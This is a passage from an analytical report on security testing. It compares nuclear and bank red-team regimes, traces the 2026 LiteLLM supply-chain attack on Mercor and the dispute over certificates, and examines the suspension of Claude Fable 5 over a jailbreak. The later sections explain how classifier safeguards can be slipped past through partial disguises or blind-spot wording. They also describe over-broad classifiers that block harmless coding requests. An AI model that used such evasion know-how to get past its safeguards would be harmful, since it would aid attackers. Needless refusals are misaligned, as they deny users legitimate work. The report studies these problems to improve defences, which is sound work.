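| Attackers imitated | A fixed design basis threat | Those whom current intelligence suggests | Those whom current intelligence suggests |
| Who attacks | Teams that the industry manages | Accredited testers whom the firm hires | Outside testers, or sometimes the firm's own staff |
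| Do defenders know? | Yes | No, apart from a small group | No, apart from a small group |
| Frequency | At least every three years | As supervisors require | At least every three years |
| Formal result | Rating for each exercise | No pass or fail | Confirmation that the test followed the rules |
| Published result | Yearly totals, without plant names | Common weaknesses, without firm names | No firm-by-firm results |

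Reliable cost figures are scarce. A nuclear inspection with two exercises took NRC inspectors about 393 hours, not counting time spent by the operator's guards or the attacking team. For an EU bank test, the compliance notes in BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190* give a typical budget of €150,000 to €500,000 over nine to 14 months, though BAUER GROUP does not have to undergo such tests itself. A large bank could easily afford even the higher figure, but it would be a serious expense for a small one, which is a good reason to make the tests compulsory only for selected firms.

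The NRC has had the clearest power to fail a site because it could declare an exercise ineffective. In extreme cases, it can also order a plant to shut down. Bank supervisors do not issue failing grades, but they can press a firm to fix the weaknesses testers found. The EU confirmation certifies only that the firm carried out the test properly, so a bank could receive it even if the red team had broken into every system it tried.

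Banks hire their own CBEST testers, just as merchants hire their own card assessors, and might prefer lenient ones. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testers between assessments and will ask those that don't to explain why. Unlike card assessors, testers may also look incompetent if they find nothing, which gives them a reason to try hard.

### What a successful defence leaves unknown

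Suppose a plant's guards stop both mock attacks in an inspection. The same calculation as for a filter that blocks every test request gives a 95% upper limit on *p*, the attackers' chance of winning each time:

$$p = 1-\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.78.$$

Two wins therefore rule out only a failure rate above 78%, and one win rules out only a rate above 95%. The exercises are still worth holding because inspectors learn much more from watching how the guards respond than from recording who won. But the score alone provides very little assurance about an individual plant, and cutting the NRC-run exercises from two to one reduced that assurance further.

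Bank tests last longer, but real attackers may take more time than the tests allow. The EU minimum is 12 weeks, while Heartland's thieves spent almost six months moving from its corporate network to its payment systems. Red teams also have to avoid harming customers, so they can show that they have reached a bank's records and backups, but they cannot destroy both to find out whether the bank would recover.

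Both regimes also depend on predicting the attacker correctly. The NRC's assumed threat stays the same until the agency revises it, and an attack that exceeds it may succeed at a plant that has passed every exercise. Banks' threat intelligence is more current, but it still comes largely from what known groups have done. The FAA had also studied past hijackers carefully when it advised crews to cooperate during hijackings.

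## Security certificates in the AI supply chain: LiteLLM and Mercor, 2026

Software companies rarely have to undergo simulated attacks like those on banks. Their business customers more often ask for a certificate showing that an outsider has examined their security, and may require one by contract. LiteLLM, open-source software that connects applications to AI models from many companies, advertised two of the best-known certificates, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. In March 2026 hackers published two releases of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and other credentials. One victim was Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. LiteLLM had obtained its certificates through Delve, a start-up that was facing accusations of fabricating evidence for its customers.

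### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

Accountants write SOC 2 reports under the rules of their American professional body, the AICPA. Companies often call the report a certificate, though strictly speaking it is not one. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The company's managers describe their system and its controls. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months, for example by checking whether a sample of departing employees lost their access on time.

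ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company must identify its risks, decide how to deal with them and keep reviewing those decisions. It must also compare its controls with a reference list of 93 and justify any it omits. A certification body audits the company's security management and normally returns every year during the certificate's three-year life.

Both leave companies much more freedom than PCI DSS does. Neither requires the auditor to attack anything, although a company can commission a penetration test and offer the results as evidence. Auditors also do not inspect each new version of a company's software, so a customer who installs an update may be running code written months after the audit.

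According to TechInformed, LiteLLM said on its website that it had SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification and that enterprise customers could ask to see the reports.

### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM's credentials

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to 19 March, when a hacking group that researchers call TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM used Trivy in the automated system that tested and published its releases.

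*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, identifies three weaknesses in that system. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to one known version, so the system ran the compromised one. Every stage of testing and publishing shared one environment. That environment also contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases, which the compromised scanner could read even though it did not need them. The attackers apparently used these credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. They did not alter LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so a customer who reviewed it there would have found nothing wrong.

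The first malicious release appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and the second soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web domain that used LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the company. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it first reported the problem to PyPI. Hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion on GitHub, and someone using the owner's account closed it. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very probably taken over the LiteLLM author's accounts.

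LiteLLM says the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads in that time. PyPI's figure is more convincing, both because PyPI runs the repository and because the longer period fits the download count better. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions. Reaching 119,000 in 40 minutes would have required almost 3,000 downloads a minute of the malicious versions alone. Over 152 minutes, the rate is about 780 a minute, or 46% of normal installations, which is plausible because many systems automatically fetch the latest version.

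Some organisations probably downloaded the releases many times, so the number of victims is much less certain. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, puts it at more than 2,500 organisations. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) quotes an Australian police estimate of more than 1,000 victims for TeamPCP's whole campaign, which also hit GitHub and the European Commission. Both figures are minimums, so they do not contradict each other. The higher one may also include organisations that installed the code but lost nothing. Police charged two men in August over their alleged membership of TeamPCP.

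### What the thieves took from Mercor

By 1 April Mercor had confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks cyberattacks, called Mercor the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim of the campaign. Mercor said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside experts were investigating. It did not confirm what the thieves had taken.

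Most of the detail comes from Lapsus$, an extortion gang with an interest in exaggerating. It offered to auction about four terabytes of data. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* lists the alleged contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users' CVs and personal data, and three terabytes of files including video interviews and identity documents. The gang also published samples. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these included what appeared to be internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

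The samples make it likely that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but they do not show how much. Australian police said TeamPCP's whole campaign stole at least 300 gigabytes, less than a tenth of what Lapsus$ claimed to have from Mercor alone. Both figures could be right if the police counted only thefts they had confirmed, or only those by TeamPCP itself. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. Security researchers said the two groups had begun working together, so TeamPCP may have passed on stolen credentials. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claims Lapsus$ made.

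Mercor's customers worried that the thieves had their training data and details of unreleased AI projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported on 4 April that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. Benzinga, citing Wired, said Meta's suspension was indefinite. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether its datasets had leaked, and said the breach had not affected its users' data.

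The contractors' losses may last longer, because they cannot replace a Social Security number or a recorded face as easily as a company replaces a password. They quickly sued, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* counted at least seven proposed class actions by 23 April, one of them covering more than 40,000 people. ComplianceHub's list of the cases includes one against Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker. The suits' claims about Mercor's security are allegations, not findings.

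Investors were less concerned. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor was seeking to double its $10 billion valuation, even though it had lost Meta's business over the breach. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at the $20 billion valuation. Mercor might have been worth more without the breach, but another supplier could reasonably conclude that investors care more about growth than about a major security failure.

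### The accusations against Delve

TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve had handled LiteLLM's certification, according to TechInformed. Apostol gives the same account in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*. Delve, which the start-up investor Y Combinator had backed, helps companies meet security standards and pass audits.

Delve's accusers said it misled customers about whether they complied, by generating false data and using auditors who approved reports without properly checking them. Delve's founder denied this and offered customers free new audits and tests. AIChief reports that an anonymous whistleblower responded by publishing documents that supposedly supported the accusations. On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would seek new certificates with the help of Vanta, one of Delve's competitors, and would find its own independent auditor.

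If the accusations are true, some of Delve's customers held certificates based on checks that nobody had properly carried out. But the accusations concern Delve's business in general, and LiteLLM's reports could have been accurate even if others were not. LiteLLM's move to a competitor does not prove that its reports were false, since any company in its position would want to distance itself from Delve. The attack does not prove it either, and treating a breach as proof of a false certificate would repeat the card industry's circular argument that a breached company cannot have been compliant.

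The free re-audits would not resolve the dispute about LiteLLM either. LiteLLM began rebuilding its release system within days of the attack, so a new auditor would examine different controls. To judge the old reports, an investigator would need to compare the evidence in them with the original auditor's working papers and with records of how LiteLLM's systems were configured at the time.

Choosing an auditor separately from the firm that prepares the evidence is an improvement, because that firm then has less influence over the result. But LiteLLM would still pay its auditor, as merchants pay their card assessors.

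### Whether a sound audit would have stopped the attack

Even if LiteLLM's certificates were entirely genuine, they may not have made much difference. Dholakia and Jaff's account suggests three changes that could each have interrupted the attack:

| Weakness | Change | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy was not pinned | Fix it to a verified copy made before the compromise | The malicious scanner would not have run |
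| All stages shared one environment | Run security scans separately from publishing | The scanner would have run but could not have read the publishing credentials |
| Publishing credentials were long-lived | Issue temporary credentials for each release | Stolen credentials would probably have expired before the attackers could use them |

PyPI warns that version labels can sometimes be moved to different code. Pinning to a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the code, is safer because changing the code changes the hash.

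These are ordinary measures, and a good auditor could have asked for them. The ISO 27001 reference list covers privileged access, supplier risks and the separation of development from live systems. SOC 2 auditors also examine how a company controls access and manages changes to its software. But neither standard specifically requires a company to pin its security scanner or use temporary publishing credentials. An auditor might have confirmed that only a few employees could publish a release, but not checked which programs could read the credentials they used.

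Using the vulnerability scanner Trivy could have counted in LiteLLM's favour in an audit, because auditors generally like to see regular scans. Trivy became a danger only five days before the malicious releases, so an auditor the previous month could have recorded a legitimate tool working properly. As with the locked cockpit door, a measure that normally improved security helped someone who had gained control of it.

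After the attack, LiteLLM set up a working group to build threat models and audit its build process and dependencies. This suggests that it had not thoroughly examined the release system as a target. A red team might have done so by replacing the Trivy scanner with a harmless program that tried to read every credential within reach. This test would have revealed the problem even if no one had predicted that Trivy would be compromised.

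A sound audit would probably have reduced the risk somewhat, but an ordinary one could easily have missed this route. Within eight days of compromising Trivy, the attackers had also tampered with another security scanner and with Telnyx, an unrelated Python package. PyPI explains that such attackers use credentials stolen from one project to break into others. Better controls at LiteLLM might therefore have protected Mercor without ending the campaign.

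### What customers could infer from the certificates

A customer who saw LiteLLM's certificates was entitled to assume that an independent auditor had examined the company. If the accusations against Delve apply to LiteLLM, that assumption was wrong, and the customer was misled whether or not the false certificates contributed to the attack.

Genuine certificates would have justified some confidence that LiteLLM had organised procedures for managing security, but not that every future release was free of malicious code. A customer would have had to read the full report, including the description of the system, the auditor's tests and any failures, to learn whether the audit covered the release system. A statement on a website that a company is certified contains none of this. The full report would have helped only customers who could obtain it, while anyone could install the free package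 from PyPI.

Customers' precautions made a large difference in March. LiteLLM says the attack did not affect people using its hosted service or its official ready-to-run Docker image, which used pinned software. Those who had pinned an earlier version of the package were also safe. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", which means installing a release only after it has reached a set age, such as three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both the malicious LiteLLM releases and the malicious Telnyx ones, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes.

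Cooldowns can delay urgent security fixes unless the customer makes an exception, and if everyone waits, fewer users will notice a bad release early. An attacker can also write code that does nothing suspicious for the first week. Cooldowns are still worth using, because independent researchers scan new releases without waiting for ordinary users to install them.

LiteLLM now signs its Docker images cryptographically, so customers can check whether an image came from the company. PyPI offers a similar check on whether a package came through its project's usual publishing system. These checks provide much more specific evidence than an annual certificate, and they could have exposed the March releases because the attackers uploaded them directly. They would not expose malicious code that an attacker inserted before LiteLLM built and signed the release.

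## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released an AI model called Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. The dispute was about the model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. No agreed standard existed for how hard a model should be to jailbreak, or for how serious a jailbreak had to be before a government stepped in, so Anthropic and the government had to argue about both while the model was offline.

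### Release after thousands of hours of testing

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. In April, Anthropic had announced a model with similar abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, and judged it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, and released Fable 5 to the public.

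The public release depended heavily on classifiers that inspect requests and answers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 sends a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying AI models. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic also trained the model to decline dangerous requests and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

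Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most harmful requests in a whole area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares the safeguards of four leading models, found none for Fable 5 in July either.

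This was good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but it did not rule out narrower ones, and Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some. The public can also spend many more hours looking for jailbreaks than the thousands the testers spent. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of 200 million users tried for an hour to get past the safeguards, that would total 20,000 hours. Most of these users would be much less skilled than the hired testers, but some might try things the testers had not.

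### Amazon's report and the directive of 12 June

Amazon was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Citing the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then met White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to restrict the model, and President Trump approved the decision.

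Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and Anthropic had to work out which report had prompted the directive.

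Accounts of the preceding hours conflict. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says that the company did not take requests to fix the problem seriously enough. The official also says Anthropic claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denies that there was a retreat and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source says officials asked Anthropic in the first call to take the model down within 90 minutes but gave no details.

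In a public account quoted in The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to fix anything. Both could be partly right if Anthropic was willing to work on a fix but not to withdraw the model in the meantime. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, which supports this reading.

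### The return of the models and the conditions attached

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, almost three weeks after the suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

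*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

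None of the three conditions specifies how well a model must resist attack. They commit Anthropic to activities, much as an information-security standard commits a company to reviewing its risks, and the government can decide later whether the results are good enough. Officials can therefore respond to new threats, but Anthropic has little idea what would cause another suspension.

Anthropic also promised to give designated officials early access to new models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test both the models and the safeguards before broad release. This could be more useful than the conditions in Lutnick's letter, because it lets people outside the company attack the controls before the public relies on them.

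The episode soon affected other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

### The government's case

Anthropic considered Fable 5 too dangerous to release without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety points out that if those safeguards were easy to get past, Fable 5 could pose much the same risk as the version Anthropic had held back. Amazon's researchers found a way past them within three days of the release. Amazon sold the model, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the model's faults.

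Officials also had to decide before anyone knew how far the jailbreak could go. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that was even fairly likely, a short suspension was a reasonable precaution, because Anthropic could restore the model later but nobody could undo a successful attack on a power grid. Waiting for proof would have given attackers time to find the same method. The Executive Brief cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group of having already used it, though the basis for that suspicion was unclear.

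The directive did not fit this threat well. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the directive would have let Americans keep using the model if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. It also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards was not new evidence about that model. The government may have used export controls because they were the quickest legal power available.

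### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It used other models to repeat Amazon's work and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models named in the exploit test, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5.

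Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and reached a similar view. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that defenders need AI models to help them in exactly this way. Her opinion carries more weight than Anthropic's own, although Anthropic chose to show her the report.

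Anthropic's broader objection was that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so treating any such jailbreak as grounds for a recall "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof supports Anthropic's claim that all safeguards are vulnerable, but it does not show that jailbreaks are easy to find or lead to anything dangerous, so a regulator could still reasonably require that they be hard to find.

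The government could reply that its standard was narrower than Anthropic suggested. The government might recall a model only if the developer considered it too dangerous to release without safeguards and had not yet fixed a known jailbreak. This rule would not have applied to most models on the market in June 2026. But it would cover more releases as models improved, and it would give developers a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous without safeguards.

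Anthropic's tests are also limited. They show that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, but the jailbreak may be capable of more. To find out, testers would have to use the same method to look for vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says that the method exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-level models. The officials who spoke to Fox Business said the opposite, but the article gives no evidence for their claim.

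The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. The government had a better case for a pause of a few days, while experts assessed the jailbreak, than for a suspension of almost three weeks.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied partly on what it calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak which fools them slightly will unlock only those requests.

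Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, and truly harmful requests score 70 or more. A developer who wanted to avoid inconveniencing anyone would block only requests that score 70 or more. An attacker could then disguise a harmful request that scores 75 to lower its score by 15 points, and get it through at 60. If the developer blocks everything from 40 upwards, the same disguise works only for blocked requests that originally scored between 40 and 54, which are mostly harmless. To get the harmful request through, the attacker would have to lower its score by more than 35 points.

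Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June reached only the margin or, at worst, ambiguous requests just beyond it. It distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

A wide margin helps only if disguises lower the score gradually. If a classifier has a blind spot, such as a form of wording that always scores 5 whatever the request, lowering the threshold from 70 to 40 will not catch requests worded that way. The margin protects well against small errors and partial disguises, but much less reliably against someone who searches for a blind spot.

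In early July Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity requests it wanted to block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
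| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing security updates; analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Amazon's findings fall only partly within the margin on this list. The vulnerabilities belong in the third row, since weaker models could find them too. But exploit development is in the second row, and Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Fable 5 produced an exploit, so the classifiers missed something they were meant to stop, even though the exploit was of little use to an attacker.

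The margin also burdens legitimate testers. Banks hire red teams to do the kind of work in the second row of the list, and a classifier cannot distinguish an authorised tester from a criminal who types the same words. Anthropic's other approach, giving Mythos 5 to organisations it has vetted, avoids this problem but leaves out defenders who are too small or unknown to be chosen.

### The new classifier and its cost

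Anthropic says the classifier it trained after the directive blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that the remaining answers may be too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but that claim does not appear in Anthropic's announcement.

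The figure covers only one known technique, and a modified version of that technique could succeed much more than 1% of the time. A developer under pressure to restore a product has good reason to fix the demonstrated problem first, and officials can easily check that it has done so. Both can then point to a clear improvement without knowing how much harder the model has become to attack.

The direct benefit of the new classifier may have been particularly small here. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also said that publicly available models could do this without any jailbreak. If so, an attacker blocked from Fable 5 could get much the same answer from Opus 4.8. The classifier would matter more if the technique could also have reached abilities that only Fable 5 had, but Anthropic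 denied that it could.

The new classifier inconveniences ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledged that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but published no figure for the increase. Resilient Cyber reports that its writer triggered the safeguards while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, and had to continue with Opus 4.8.

When dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier stops will be harmless. Suppose one session in 10,000 is dangerous and the safeguards activate in 5% of sessions, the upper limit Anthropic gave at launch. Of the 500 sessions affected in every 10,000, at least 499 would be harmless. Interrupting them may be justified to stop a serious cyberattack, especially as most of the affected users still get an answer from a weaker model. It is harder to justify when the blocked information is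 available elsewhere.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic wanted developers and governments to have a common way of judging how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
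|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted researcher knows it | It is already public |

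The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can't lower this level but can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has produced an exceptionally dangerous result or if no quick fix exists. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

The scores can be added even though the danger of a jailbreak depends on how the criteria combine. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last, so the scores work roughly like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The special rule for capability gain is consistent with this, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

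Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken an AI model at that time and used it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If the jailbreak worked only on Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. But an assessor could raise the final level, because the scale allows this when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software.

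If somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The model has done the same thing as in the first case, but attackers gain no capability because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

By this reasoning, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would probably get CJS-0 too, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Anthropic proposed the scale during a dispute about that jailbreak, so it had a stake in the result.

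### Whether to measure against tools attackers already have

The comparison with existing tools still makes sense for deciding what to fix first. A developer with limited staff should spend more time on a jailbreak that lets attackers do something new than on one that only produces textbook information. Without the comparison, a government might withdraw a model over information that any search engine provides.

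The existing tools include other AI models, which creates a problem. Suppose two companies each sell a model that a jailbreak can turn into the same dangerous hacking tool. Each company can say that the jailbreak of its model adds nothing because attackers could use the other model, and both jailbreaks would get CJS-0. Yet if both companies fixed the problem, attackers would lose the tool. The developer with the weakest safeguards could in effect lower the standard for everyone else.

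Anthropic's comparison included five of its own models, but a company should not be able to excuse a weakness in a new product by pointing to the same weakness in an old one that it could also fix. A better baseline would include only tools that nobody can realistically take away from attackers, such as published scanners and models whose weights anyone can download. Assessors could report separately what other companies' models can do, so that all the affected companies have a reason to act.

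Models that reach the same result can also differ in how much effort they need. A weaker model might find a flaw only after many attempts, or after someone has narrowed down where to look, while a stronger one finds it immediately among thousands of files. Anthropic's scale partly accounts for this by giving a high score to jailbreaks that speed up experts, but a test that checks only whether another model can reach the same answer would miss the difference. Anthropic did not say how many attempts the weaker models needed to reproduce Amazon's findings.

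A secret jailbreak that took months to develop scores zero on discoverability, which is reasonable for estimating how soon ordinary criminals will have it. But a foreign intelligence service can spend months on the work and would not announce its success. The score is therefore a better measure of how quickly a jailbreak will spread than of whether a determined adversary already has it.

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and Resilient Cyber sees a warning in that system's history. For years the US government set deadlines for fixing flaws largely by their CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. The government has since adopted a method that considers these factors. Similarly, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less worrying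 than the same jailbreak of an AI agent that controls a company's servers.

The article also objects to a scale run by the companies whose products it rates, and would prefer one run by an independent body such as OWASP, a security organisation with its own scoring system for AI. The writer is a founding member of that scoring project, but the concern about self-assessment is fair. The same concern applied in November, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. More companies may adopt the Forum's scale, but it is still an industry scale rather than an independent one.

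### Where outside researchers can report a jailbreak

A severity scale is useful only if developers hear about jailbreaks. Amazon could easily reach both Anthropic and the White House, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that most researchers lack such easy access. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety training programme, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers.

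They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. To report one that produced help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreements could keep findings secret indefinitely, even after a fix, and it was unclear whether researchers could warn another company whose model had the same weakness. The companies also graded the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers could not see.

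Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either had no programme for reporting security flaws or excluded jailbreaks from it. Google argued that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and referred users to the feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to explain a technique. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

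Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may prefer not to know, because a record of a warning could later help someone sue them for negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence, which an understaffed safety team could also cause. A researcher who gets no answer has to choose between keeping quiet and publishing something that criminals could use.

The channel Anthropic opened for Fable 5 after the suspension is much better. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the channel does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to government pressure, since Anthropic's programme for those weapons remained closed even though the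 potential harm is at least as great.

They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected company and the relevant government agencies at the same time. Researchers could publish their findings after companies had a limited time to make repairs. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center.

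Such a body could have given Anthropic and the government the same written evidence, an outside estimate of the jailbreak's severity and a deadline for fixing it. Instead, on 12 June the two sides were arguing over a report that Anthropic could identify only by guessing, and over what each had told the other by phone. The body still might not have prevented the Fable 5 suspension, because the government could have acted on its own.

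## Measuring what it costs to break an AI model's safeguards

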